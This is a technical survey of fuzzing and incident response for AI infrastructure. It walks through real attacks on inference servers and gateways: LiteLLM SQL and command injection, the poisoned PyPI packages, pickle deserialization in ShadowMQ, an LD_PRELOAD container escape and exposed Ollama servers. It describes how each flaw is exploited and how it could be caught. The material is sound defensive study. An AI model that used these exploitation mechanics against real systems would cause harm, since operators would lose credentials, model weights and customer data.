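# Fuzzing and Security Detection and Response for Large AI Systems and Their Infrastructure

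## What is being protected, and how fuzzing and detection and response work

Fuzzing tests software by automatically generating many inputs, running the program on each one and watching for failures. Detection and response means noticing an intruder in a computer system, limiting the damage and restoring the systems. Both are older than large AI models. Software companies fuzz browsers and image decoders, and banks and hospitals pay people to watch their networks. Companies that train and serve large models need both for the same reasons, and also because a finished model is a set of files, so anyone who copies the files has the model.

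### From a user's question to the GPU, and a training job

A question to a chatbot first reaches a gateway, the server that receives requests from outside. The gateway checks who is asking and decides which machine should answer. Kubernetes' *Introduction* to its inference gateway describes how the gateway picks the pool of servers that run the right model and passes the request's details to a routing component. That component compares measurements from the servers, such as how busy they are or what text they already hold in memory, and chooses one. The gateway then forwards the request to that server.

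The chosen server runs an inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, which is software that runs a trained model and answers many users' requests at once. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how vLLM handled a request as of August 2025. The engine splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model reads as numbers, and puts the request in a queue. At each step, a scheduler selects which requests to advance. The engine joins their tokens into one long sequence, even if they come from different users, and runs the model on it, with masks that prevent the model from using one request's tokens when processing another. Each pass usually adds one token to each reply, and the passes repeat until the reply is complete. To avoid recomputing earlier text, the engine stores intermediate results in a KV cache, in blocks of 16 tokens by default, and it can reuse a block when a later request opens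 with the same text. Several customers' data therefore sits in the same GPU's memory, separated only by the engine's bookkeeping.

A deep learning library such as PyTorch does the arithmetic. Its basic object is the tensor, a block of numbers with any number of dimensions. A list has one dimension and a table has two. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (Qin, Naziri and colleagues, 2025) describes such a library as a stack of its own, with a convenient Python or C++ interface on top and low-level code underneath, in separate versions for ordinary processors and graphics processors (GPUs). A function that runs on a GPU is called a GPU kernel, and launching one typically starts thousands of parallel threads. The driver, which runs with the operating system's privileges, sends the work to the GPU.

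All of this usually runs in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs, and the operating system isolates it from other programs on the machine. Containers on one machine share its operating-system kernel, so they are less isolated from each other than separate machines are. Kubernetes, an open-source system, deploys, scales and manages containers automatically. In Microsoft Azure's glossary, a machine in the cluster is a node, a unit of one or more containers is a pod, and the control plane is the set of components that decide where pods run. Kubernetes also holds passwords and access tokens for the programs it manages and attaches their storage.

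A training job uses many of the same layers but has no outside user. An engineer submits the job, the cluster manager starts containers on many nodes, and the containers read training data from storage. The library turns each calculation into GPU kernels, and the machines exchange results over a fast network. At intervals, the job saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current model weights, to storage. The last checkpoint goes to the inference servers. According to *CloakLM* (2026), training tends to run on uniform, purpose-built clusters under fairly tight control, while inference spreads the same unchanging weights over rented accelerators and shared data centres. That would make the weights more exposed during inference than during training.

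### What attackers are after

| Layer | What an attacker wants there |
|---|---|
| Gateway | Keys to model providers' services, customers' prompts, free use of the model |
| Inference engine | Prompts and replies in memory, the loaded weights, GPU time, an outage |
| Deep learning library | A way to run code inside the process that holds weights and data |
| GPU kernels and driver | Other customers' data in GPU memory, control of the whole machine |
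| Container | A way out to the machine and its other containers |
| Kubernetes | Stored credentials, the power to start or stop programs on any node |
| Storage | Weights and training data, to copy or to alter |

Security engineers usually sort such harms into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies these categories to language models. Confidentiality covers prompts, credentials and training data, and integrity covers the model's behaviour and logs. Losses of availability include those caused by attacks that leave the service running but flood it with expensive requests until the owner cannot afford the bill.

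Attackers often get in through simple mistakes. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) gives the example of an inference server left without a login, which lets anyone who can reach it use its GPUs and copy or poison its models. If the exposed service is a workflow tool that can run code, an attacker can run any program on the host over the network. This kind of flaw, called remote code execution, is usually the most serious. A configuration file on a public web address can expose credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that people and programs use to prove who they are. Thieves can use stolen credentials to run models at the owner's expense, which *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) calls "LLMjacking".

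Prompts can leak without an attacker. In 2023, a bug in ChatGPT's serving system exposed some users' data to other users. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) cites this incident in a survey of five widely used AI software systems, including PyTorch and TensorFlow. Each system had a large body of code and exploitable flaws on record. Engineers call each numbered entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities a CVE.

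Weights are much larger than the other things an attacker might steal. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes, while a credential is a few dozen characters. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) starts from an attacker who has already broken into the inference server and can read the weights unencrypted, but still has to transfer them out unnoticed. This gives defenders a last chance to stop the theft, which they do not have with a stolen password.

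### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzers are usually classified by how much information they have about the program, as in *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026). A toy example from the documentation of LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a fuzzing engine that comes with the Clang compiler, shows how the classes differ. The program checks whether the first character of its input is H, then whether the second is I, then whether the third is an exclamation mark, and it crashes if all three match.

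A black-box fuzzer observes only the program's output. If it picks three bytes at random, each try has a one in 256³ chance, or about one in 16.8 million, of triggering the crash. A white-box fuzzer analyses the code to work out which input would satisfy the checks. One technique for this, symbolic execution, treats the input as a set of unknowns and solves for them, which is precise but slow on large programs. A grey-box fuzzer records only coverage, meaning which parts of the program each input caused to run. An input that starts with H passes the first check and runs code that no earlier input reached. The fuzzer keeps that input and varies it until one variation starts with HI, and so on, so it can guess the characters one at a time. In LLVM's sample log, the fuzzer starts with no example inputs, and the last entry before the crash is run 1,832.

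Coverage-guided fuzzing is the form that matters most in what follows. The loop is short:

```
corpus = seeds                        # example inputs to start from
seen   = coverage of all seeds        # code reached so far

repeat until time runs out:
    parent = pick one input from corpus
    child  = mutate(parent)           # change a byte, splice two inputs...
    result = run harness on child     # sanitizers watch the run

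    if oracle calls result a failure:
        save child and stack trace    # report
    else if child reached code not in seen:
        add child to corpus           # keep
        add its coverage to seen
    else:
        discard child
```

The seeds should be chosen with some care. For a graphics library, they might be a few dozen small image files, some valid and some broken. According to LLVM, libFuzzer will run without seeds but does worse when the code expects complex, structured input, because it then has to find the whole format by chance.

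Most of the human labour goes into the harness, the small program that turns the fuzzer's output into a valid call to the code under test. Someone has to write one because a library can't run on its own. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) gives a harness four duties: turn raw bytes into typed arguments, call the library's functions in a sensible order, handle errors without crashing, and release any memory it allocates. It should also be fast and behave the same way every time, because a harness that makes random choices will cause the fuzzer to register new behaviour where there is none. A bad harness crashes because of its own faults, and *Orion* (2025) warns that these spurious crashes can hide real ones. Even so, Google's OSS-Fuzz service uses handwritten harnesses to fuzz more than 1,000 open-source projects continuously.

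Many dangerous errors do not crash a program by themselves. For example, a program can read a few bytes past the end of a buffer and keep running. A sanitizer checks for such errors while the program runs and, when it finds one, stops the program and reports what went wrong. AddressSanitizer, the best known, catches reads and writes outside a buffer and the use of memory that the program has already freed.

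An oracle is the rule a test uses to decide whether an outcome is a failure. *ToFu* (2026), which presents a fuzzer for the tools that language models call, distinguishes coverage, which identifies the inputs worth pursuing, from the oracle, which determines which of those inputs broke a rule. A fuzzer with excellent coverage and a weak oracle will trigger bugs without detecting them. Yet *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that common practice still relies largely on crashes as the only oracle.

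### Tensors, silent failures and GPU code

Fuzzing AI software requires changes to this recipe, including how inputs are built. A tensor has a data type, a number of dimensions, a size along each dimension (together, its shape) and the elements themselves. A tensor of shape (3, 4, 5) holds 60 elements. Operations can add their own rules; PyTorch's remainder function, given two tensors, requires their shapes to match. Most raw random bytes would fail the first check and never reach the arithmetic, so the harness has to build a valid tensor from whatever bytes it receives. In the harness that Qin and colleagues describe for the remainder function, the first byte selects one of 12 data types. The byte 0x13, for example, is 19, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 12, and type 7 is a 32-bit floating-point number. Later bytes set the dimensions in the same way. Because the harness handles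 this conversion, the fuzzer can keep mutating bytes without using any information about tensors.

The oracle has to change too, since many of the failures that matter leave the program running. A library may return wrong numbers, or an inference engine may send one customer's text to another. Memory sanitizers won't detect either failure, so the test needs something to compare the result with. It can run the same calculation on a CPU and a GPU and compare the results, or change the input in a way that has a known effect on the output, which is called metamorphic testing. Numerical code makes these comparisons difficult because two chips can round differently without either being wrong. Tightening the tolerance catches more bugs but also produces many false alarms.

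Ordinary fuzzers get almost no information about what code does on a GPU. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, 2026) gives a small example from CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system. A GPU kernel adds two lists of *n* numbers, but it checks for "less than or equal to *n*" instead of "less than *n*", so one thread writes just past the end of the list. The overflow is too small for the GPU to raise an error, and AddressSanitizer misses it because it checks only CPU memory. NVIDIA's own sanitizer catches it, but cannot run in the same process as the tool that measures GPU coverage because both depend on the same interfaces. Without GPU coverage, the fuzzer can detect that the program launched a kernel but not which branches the threads took. Much of NVIDIA's library code is also closed, so outsiders cannot recompile it with coverage measurement built in.

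### The detection and response loop

Detection and response is also a loop, but it runs on live systems and against an opponent. The standard American guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* from the standards agency NIST (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), divides the work into Detect, Respond and Recover, with lessons fed back at every stage.

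Suppose an inference server starts sending far more data than usual to an unfamiliar address at night. The server and the network produce telemetry, the logs and measurements that systems send to a security team. The traffic meets a detection rule, which is a condition over that telemetry, and the rule raises an alert. An analyst then performs triage, which means deciding whether the threat is real and how serious it is. The cause may be harmless, such as an engineer moving a backup. If there is an intruder, the next step is containment, in which the team isolates the server and revokes its credentials to cut off access. Then the team removes what the intruder left behind, such as malicious programs and extra accounts, and fixes the weakness that let the intruder in. Recovery means rebuilding the machines or restoring them from backups that someone has checked are clean. Finally, the team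 works out what happened and changes its rules, software or habits.

The order is less tidy in practice. Nelson and colleagues describe a tension between stopping an intruder at once and watching for a while to learn how far the intrusion reaches. Waiting gives the intruder time for lateral movement, which means moving from the first compromised machine to others. But a team that responds too quickly may clean the one server it knows about and leave the intruder active on others.

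Two durations measure how well the loop runs. Time to detect is the interval between an intruder's first action and when defenders notice it. Time to contain runs from then until the intruder's access is gone. Security firms report something close to time to detect as dwell time, the period an intruder spends inside before detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives figures from investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025. Median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and in espionage cases it was 122 days. In 52% of cases the victims found the first evidence themselves; the rest learned of it from outside. Mandiant links the rise in dwell time to intruders who stay in devices at the network's edge, which typically produce little telemetry. Some intruders using one backdoor on such devices stayed for nearly 400 days, so a company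 that deletes its logs after 90 days would have no record of how they got in.

These numbers cover many industries and only the cases that reached Mandiant, so they don't measure AI companies specifically. They still give a rough idea of how long intruders go undetected, and two weeks inside a data centre is plenty of time to copy a large file slowly.

### How the two fit together

Fuzzing removes software flaws before attackers use them, while detection and response deals with the flaws that remain and with intrusions that don't depend on a software flaw. Of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, 32% began with the exploitation of a software vulnerability. This was the most common route, but about two-thirds of intrusions began some other way. Fuzzing can't prevent voice phishing, in which an attacker talks an employee into granting access, for example by getting a help desk to reset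 someone else's password. Voice phishing accounted for 11% of the intrusions, and a foothold from an earlier compromise for 10%.

When attackers get in by exploiting a flaw, finding it early matters a great deal. Kutscher estimates the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days, meaning that attackers were on average using flaws a week before a patch existed. Installing patches promptly is too late for those flaws, but a developer who fuzzed the code a month earlier might have found them in time.

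Findings from each loop are also useful in the other. When investigators trace an intrusion to a malformed file or request, developers can add that input to the fuzzing corpus, both as a seed for finding related flaws and as a permanent check that the fix still works. When a fuzzer finds a flaw that will take weeks to fix, the security team can write a rule to detect attempts to exploit it in the meantime.

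## How attackers get into AI infrastructure

Attackers who broke into AI infrastructure in 2026 mostly used weaknesses that other business software has had for years, such as missing permission checks or commands built from untrusted input. Researchers have also found flaws in inference engines and GPU tooling that could lead to more damage, but reported no attacks using them.

### Servers without a password

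Some attackers get in through inference servers left open to the internet, without exploiting a software flaw. GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, set up decoy servers that posed as Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own hardware. The decoys recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026.

Two internet addresses produced 80,469 of the sessions over eleven days from 28 December, so the total is less alarming than it sounds. They sent innocuous prompts to more than 73 model endpoints (addresses at which a server accepts one kind of request). They sent "hi" 32,716 times and often asked how many states the United States has. The aim was probably to learn which models would answer without setting off an alert, and so to find badly configured proxies that give free access to paid models. GreyNoise attributes this campaign to a professional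 attacker because the same two addresses have long been used to exploit other vulnerabilities.

A smaller campaign tried to make the decoys fetch a model from an address the sender controlled. This is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request on the attacker's behalf, often to an internal system that outsiders can't reach. GreyNoise thinks these senders were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters. The 91,403 sessions were probes of decoys, not break-ins, and most came from one operation.

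Other attackers have used request forgery to steal credentials. Arghire (2026), in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, reports that they exploited CVE-2026-64849, a critical flaw in MLflow, a program for tracking machine learning experiments.

### Gateways that hold everyone's keys

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes an organisation's requests to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers. It stores the keys for all of them, so one compromised gateway can expose every account. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports 97 million downloads a month. Between May and September 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added three LiteLLM flaws to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

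The May entry, CVE-2026-42208, is an SQL injection flaw. SQL is a language for querying databases, and LiteLLM checks a client's key by looking it up in one. According to Sysdig, a cloud security company, the affected versions pasted the key straight into the text of the query. A single quotation mark in the key ended the quoted text early, and the database treated the rest of the key as instructions. An attacker didn't need a valid key because the flaw was in the key check itself. Sysdig saw the first exploit 36 hours after the advisory came out. According to NIST's record, CISA listed the flaw on 8 May and set a deadline of 11 May for fixing it.

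CVE-2026-42271 is a flaw in LiteLLM, which can connect models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). LiteLLM lets administrators preview a tool server before saving it. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* describes how two preview endpoints accepted a full configuration, including a command to start the tool server, and ran that command on the gateway's own machine. The endpoints checked for a valid key but not for administrator rights, so anyone with even the most limited key could run any command. Researchers at the security firm Horizon3.ai then showed that a flaw in Starlette, the web framework underneath LiteLLM, let attackers do this without a key.

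Microsoft (2026) documented real compromises of this kind in August. According to Cyber Security News's summary of the LiteLLM case, Microsoft had high confidence that the attackers had probably chained these two flaws. Their first program read the settings of the container's main process, searched them for keys, tokens and passwords, and sent the results out. In another case, attackers probably got in through an exposed Kestra server, which runs automated workflows. They ran shell commands, looked for other containers and installed a cryptocurrency miner.

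The third LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-59822, let in callers whose keys had failed the check. *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), an advisory from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, explains that a made-up token could trigger a fallback path meant for another login system. That path replaced the failed result with an empty authorisation record, and the gateway let the request through to its tools. CISA added this flaw and the Starlette and Kestra flaws to its list of exploited flaws on 2 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

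In October the security company Check Point published two more vulnerabilities in the gateway. CVE-2026-35029 let any user, even one with read-only access, change the gateway's central configuration. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an attacker could then make the gateway load malicious Python code from cloud storage. CVE-2026-59823, another request forgery vulnerability, let an attacker redirect the gateway's outgoing requests, which contained provider keys, to a server of their choice. Neither outlet mentions attacks using these two vulnerabilities, but attackers had needed less than two days to exploit the SQL injection.

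### The poisoned LiteLLM packages

On 24 March 2026 attackers reached LiteLLM's users without exploiting any flaw in its code. They began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran each time it built a release. LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, list three mistakes that helped them:

- The build process did not pin Trivy to a known version, so it picked up a compromised one.
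- All the build steps shared one environment.
- That environment held long-lived passwords for publishing releases.

The compromised scanner could read those passwords, and the attackers used them to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index that Python programmers install packages from. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them.

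FutureSearch, which first reported the attack, describes the second package in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The package contained a file that ran whenever any Python program started on the machine. The file collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address that LiteLLM does not own. If it found a Kubernetes token, it also read all the secrets in the cluster and tried to start a privileged pod on every node to install a backdoor, so a single installation could have compromised a company's whole cluster.

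FutureSearch noticed the malware because it had a bug. The malicious file started a new Python process, which ran the file again, and this repeated until an engineer's machine crashed. Without that bug, the packages might have stayed up much longer. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image used pinned versions.

### ShadowMQ: one flaw copied between inference engines

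A large model often runs as several processes on several machines, which pass messages to each other. Many inference engines send these messages with a library called ZeroMQ. Its Python version has a function, recv_pyobj, that receives a message and deserializes it, which means turning its bytes back into a Python object. The function does this with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. Pickle data can include instructions to call functions, and loading the data runs those functions. Anyone who can send a message to a socket that the engine reads with recv_pyobj can therefore run code on the machine.

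Oligo Security found this pattern, which it named ShadowMQ, in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, on a socket that did not authenticate senders. Its researchers then found nearly the same code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research system Sarathi-Serve. Developers had copied some of it from one project to another; the vulnerable file in SGLang, for example, opens with the comment "Adapted from vLLM".

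The fixes varied in quality. Meta and Modular replaced pickle with formats that carry only data. NVIDIA began checking that each message came from a sender with a secret key. vLLM changed its default to a newer engine without the flaw but, according to The Hacker News, did not repair the old one, so anyone who switched back would still have been vulnerable. When Oligo published its findings, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Sarathi-Serve had none.

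Oligo demonstrated the attack on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but reported no real intrusions. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet. This count overstates the number of vulnerable inference servers because the search picks up any program that uses ZeroMQ. Oligo says only that some of the sockets clearly belonged to production inference servers.

### Escaping a container through GPU tooling

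A container can't use a GPU until software on the host connects it to the driver. On NVIDIA hardware, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit does this by running a small program, called a hook, as each container is created. The hook runs outside the container with full administrator rights (root).

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains CVE-2025-23266, in which the hook inherited environment variables from the container. Environment variables are named settings that a program receives from whatever starts it. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD makes a program load a library file before it does anything else. The hook also ran with the container's files as its working directory. An attacker could therefore use a three-line build file to create a container image that included a malicious library and set LD_PRELOAD to point to it. The toolkit would then load the library as root.

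The danger is greatest at cloud companies that run customers' own containers on shared GPU machines, because a customer who escapes their container can reach other customers' data and models. The attack arrives inside the container image, so the host doesn't have to be on the public internet. Wiz reported the flaw in May 2025, and NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July. Three days later, CISA's assessment in the public CVE record listed exploitation as "none". That is little evidence of whether attackers used the flaw in the following months, when slower customers had yet to update.

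### The AI category at Pwn2Own

Wiz had made that report at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers attack current products on stage for prize money. The 2025 contest was the first with an AI category. *Breaking AI Inference Systems*, by Ventuzelo and Benazzouz, describes the category's six targets from the contestants' point of view. Chroma, Redis and pgvector are databases or database extensions that AI applications use to search text by meaning. The other three targets were Ollama, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit and Triton, NVIDIA's inference server. The ten attempts went as follows.

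| Target | Attempts | Full wins | Collisions | Failures | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triton | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 | $90,000 |
| Redis | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $40,000 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $30,000 |
| Chroma | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $20,000 |
| Ollama, pgvector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 | $180,000 |

A collision is a working attack that uses a bug somebody has already reported or found, and it earns a smaller prize. The organisers' results, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025), and later daily posts record that all four collisions were with bugs NVIDIA knew about but had not yet patched. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz attribute the number of collisions to an internal audit. Once NVIDIA learned that Triton and the toolkit were targets, it had four engineers audit both, and they found more than 20 bugs. This is good evidence for auditing, since four people with the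 source code found the same bugs as several of the world's best outside teams. The speed of repair was less impressive, as NVIDIA published 17 CVEs in August and five more in September, three to four months after the contest.

One of those September fixes was for a command injection bug that Ventuzelo and Benazzouz's company, FuzzingLabs, had used against Triton. To run models written in Python, Triton inserted the model's name into a command for the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, without removing characters that have a special meaning there. The team sent a normal request over the network to load a model, using a made-up name that closed the expected argument and added a command of its own. Triton's machine ran that command. The flaw, CVE-2025-23316, has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and the team earned $15,000 for it as a collision. The only full win against Triton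 went to a team called Qrious Secure, which, Childs writes, needed a chain of four bugs.

The 2026 contest had more AI targets, including LiteLLM. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that one contestant took over LiteLLM with three bugs, including a request forgery and a code injection, and won $40,000. Contestants also got into Chroma, LM Studio (a program for running models locally) and NVIDIA's Megatron Bridge, a library for training models. The Container Toolkit was exploited twice, once on the second day through a use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released. Excluding coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, which had their own category, awards for AI infrastructure totaled $291,250, out of $1,298,250 for the whole contest.

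Nine of the 2026 infrastructure attempts were full wins, and the published descriptions mention a memory, integer or timing error in only two of them. The other wins with descriptions mostly involved injections, forged requests and badly checked names or file paths. Contestants choose bugs they can exploit reliably on stage, so this isn't a representative sample of the bugs in the software. Still, a team that fuzzed these products only for crashes would probably have missed most of the winning bugs.

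### What would catch each kind of flaw

Ordinary fuzzing works best on memory errors. The winning Redis attack in 2025 exploited a use-after-free bug, which AddressSanitizer is built to catch. The bug was in the part of Redis that runs users' Lua scripts, so a fuzzer would have needed working scripts as seeds. FuzzingLabs found an overflow in Ollama by fuzzing it with malformed model files, and had nearly finished an attack when a large rewrite of Ollama's code removed the bug.

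Injection flaws don't usually cause crashes, so a fuzzer needs a suitable oracle to find them. For Triton, the harness could put a unique marker in each model name, along with quotation marks and semicolons, and report a failure whenever the shell runs the marker as a command. For the LiteLLM key check, the oracle could check for database syntax errors, which a stray quotation mark would cause. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, is a strong alternative for both bugs because each involved a simple path from a network request to a shell command or a database query, which such a tool can trace. Fuzzing is more useful when the value passes through several programs or languages.

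An oracle for server-side request forgery already exists. The tester puts an address they control into every field that might hold one, then waits to see whether the server contacts it. The senders in GreyNoise's smaller campaign were using this method.

A missing permission check is harder to detect because the program runs as written. LiteLLM's preview feature was supposed to start a command, so an oracle that watched for new processes would have raised an alarm on every legitimate use. The flaw was that users who weren't administrators could also call the feature. A test can find this only if someone specifies that these endpoints are for administrators only, and the harness then calls each one with a low-privilege key and reports any success. With a few hundred endpoints and a handful of roles, a simple loop would cover every combination, and mutation would add little. Mutation is more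 useful for testing the rule that no invented key may open a session. In CVE-2026-59822, that rule was broken by a fallback path that a developer writing tests by hand could easily forget.

ShadowMQ flaws are easier to find by searching the code than by fuzzing. Random bytes from a fuzzer would mostly cause harmless decoding errors, and a message that ran an attacker's command could leave the engine running normally, so a fuzzer watching for crashes could miss it. The dangerous call, however, can be found by searching for its name. Oligo's researchers found the first case by noticing that call and the others by looking for it elsewhere. This kind of search doesn't work for flaws that appear only when many requests overlap, because no single line of code reveals them.

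The container escape also calls for review, but by a person. Passing settings to a hook is normal, and so is loading a library named in LD_PRELOAD. The flaw is in the combination, and a fuzzer would have to guess the variable's name and supply a working library to find it. A reviewer who listed everything that a root process takes from an untrusted container would have had a much better chance of finding it.

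In the remaining cases, the software's source code has no flaw to find. Testing LiteLLM's source could not have revealed the March malware, because the attackers never put it there. A company could compare a package with its public source before installing it, but few do this for every dependency. LiteLLM made that comparison for its earlier releases after the attack. Otherwise, the signs appear at run time, as traffic to an unfamiliar address or new privileged pods. An open server is a fault in configuration, not source code, and the operator can find it by scanning the company's own addresses from outside or by noticing strangers' requests in the logs.

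| What would catch it | Class of flaw | Case | Attacks on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing with a crash oracle | Memory error | Redis use-after-free, Ollama overflow | Redis: contest only. Ollama: none reported |
| Fuzzing with a special oracle, or static analysis | Command or SQL injection | Triton model name, LiteLLM key check | Triton: contest only. LiteLLM: yes |
| Fuzzing with a special oracle (a callback address) | Request forgery | MLflow | Yes |
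| Fuzzing with a special oracle (a written access rule), or code review | Missing or broken access check | LiteLLM preview endpoints and fallback login | Yes |
| Static analysis | Unsafe deserialization | ShadowMQ | Demonstrations only |
| Code review | Untrusted settings in a root process | CVE-2025-23266 | Contest; none known in July 2025 |
| Detection at run time, or comparing package and source | Poisoned package | LiteLLM, March 2026 | Yes |
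| Detection at run time, including scans from outside | Server without a password | GreyNoise's Ollama decoys | Mass probing |

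## Fuzzing deep learning libraries and compilers

PyTorch and TensorFlow do most of their arithmetic in C++, which allows the memory errors that fuzzing catches best. But random inputs seldom reach the arithmetic, because each function first checks its arguments and rejects incompatible ones. Much of the research on fuzzing these libraries is about getting past those checks, and the rest is about detecting wrong results from inputs the functions accept.

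### Why random inputs fail

When a program multiplies two tensors element by element, PyTorch first compares their dimension sizes, starting from the right. In each position, the sizes must be equal, one of them must be 1, or one tensor must have no dimension left. Shapes (5, 3, 4, 1) and (3, 1, 1) are compatible, but shapes (3, 4) and (2, 4) are not, so PyTorch raises an error before multiplying anything.

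This rule is called broadcasting. PyTorch's page on addition mentions it, but the definition is on another page. Some rules appear nowhere in the documentation. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (Naziri, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ConvTranspose2d, an image-processing function whose output padding must be smaller than its stride.

The validity rate is the share of generated inputs that a function accepts without such an error. When Naziri and colleagues generated inputs at random, the rate averaged 13.9% but varied widely between functions. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, accepted 66% of random inputs, while the function for least common multiples accepted none.

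Invalid inputs can expose bugs in the input checks, but most of the code runs only after those checks pass. A high validity rate isn't enough, because a fuzzer could reach 100% by sending the same valid tensor every time.

### Where valid inputs come from

FreeFuzz (2022) runs open-source programs on a modified library that records each call, then mutates the recorded arguments. Mutating a working call may break it. *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning* (2026) points out that FreeFuzz learns which data types a function takes but not how the tensors' shapes must relate to one another.

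IvySyn (2023) tested the C++ layer directly. C++ functions declare the type of every argument, so IvySyn could mutate each argument by type and avoid some of the guesswork. When a C++ function crashed, IvySyn looked for a Python call that caused the same crash, since most users write Python. It didn't measure coverage, and newer tools have surpassed it, but some of them still test in C++ and confirm crashes in Python.

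Other tools extract argument constraints from documentation. DocTer, also from 2022, looks for fixed patterns of wording. For PyTorch's addition function, it finds each argument's type but not the broadcasting rule that connects the arguments. *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries* (2026) introduces VistaFuzz, which uses a language model to extract the constraints from each function's documentation once. An ordinary program then generates the tests, so running more tests doesn't require more calls to the model. VistaFuzz reached more PyTorch and TensorFlow functions and covered more code than DocTer and FreeFuzz, though it benefited from four more years of progress in language models.

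The library's code contains the rules it actually enforces on inputs, including undocumented ones. ACETest works backwards from the places where the code raises an error to find which arguments lead there, then gives the conditions to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of formulas. Pathfinder runs inputs, records which branches they take and infers approximate conditions. Both have trouble with broadcasting, because the check is inside a loop at the end of a long chain of function calls, and the number of possible paths grows too quickly.

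Centaur, a tool by Naziri and colleagues, combines a language model with a solver. The model proposes rules for valid inputs in a formal grammar, Centaur discards any that a known valid input breaks, and the solver generates new inputs that satisfy the rest. About 98% of Centaur's PyTorch inputs were valid, compared with 43% for TitanFuzz, an earlier tool. But Centaur covered about 200 more branches per function than TitanFuzz on average, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the additional valid inputs evidently ran code that the other tools had already reached.

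TitanFuzz uses a language model to write entire test programs. This works because models are trained on a lot of PyTorch code and learn many of its rules, but generating each test with a model is slow. TitanFuzz's published validity rates on PyTorch range from 43% to 90% across studies. The studies used different functions, library versions and settings, so validity rates from separate papers can't be compared reliably.

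### FlashFuzz, byte by byte

FlashFuzz, the tool that Qin and colleagues built for their study, uses a language model only to write the harness. The model receives documentation for the function being tested, a template, and helper functions that turn bytes into tensors. If the harness doesn't compile or doesn't call the right function, FlashFuzz describes the problem to the model and asks again. Once the harness works, libFuzzer can run it millions of times without the model.

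Each input is a string of 128 bytes. The table shows how the harness for PyTorch's remainder function reads one input. In the table, "mod" means the remainder after division.

| Bytes | Content | Calculation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0x13, which is 19 | 19 mod 12 = 7 | Type 7, float32 |
| 2 | 0x0A, which is 10 | 10 mod 4 = 2 | Two dimensions |
| 3–10 | Two four-byte numbers | Each mod 16 | Shape (3, 4) |
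| 11–58 | 48 bytes | 12 elements × 4 bytes | The values |

Changing one byte can produce a very different tensor that is still well formed. If the fuzzer changes the first byte to 0x14 (20), the remainder becomes 8, which stands for int8, a one-byte integer. The shape is still (3, 4), but the harness now reads 12 bytes of values instead of 48, and the values are different. If the fuzzer instead changes the second byte to 0x0B (11), the tensor gets a third dimension. The harness reads four more bytes to find that dimension's size, and in the study's example the shape becomes (3, 4, 2), with 24 elements that take up 96 bytes.

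Because the input has a fixed length, the bytes can run out before a tensor is full, and the harness then fills the remaining elements with ones. A float32 tensor of shape (15, 15, 15) needs 13,500 bytes, so all but 28 of its 3,375 elements would be ones. This makes it hard for the harness to find bugs that depend on varied values throughout a large tensor.

When a function has more rules for its inputs, the harness must do more to satisfy them. TensorFlow's Conv2D slides a small filter over an image. The image and the filter must each have four dimensions, the filter must match the image's number of channels, and the first and last of the four stride values must be 1. The generated harness fixes the number of dimensions and those two strides, and copies the channel count from the image to the filter. This makes more inputs valid, but the fuzzer can no longer test what happens when a caller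 breaks one of those rules.

### What the FlashFuzz study found

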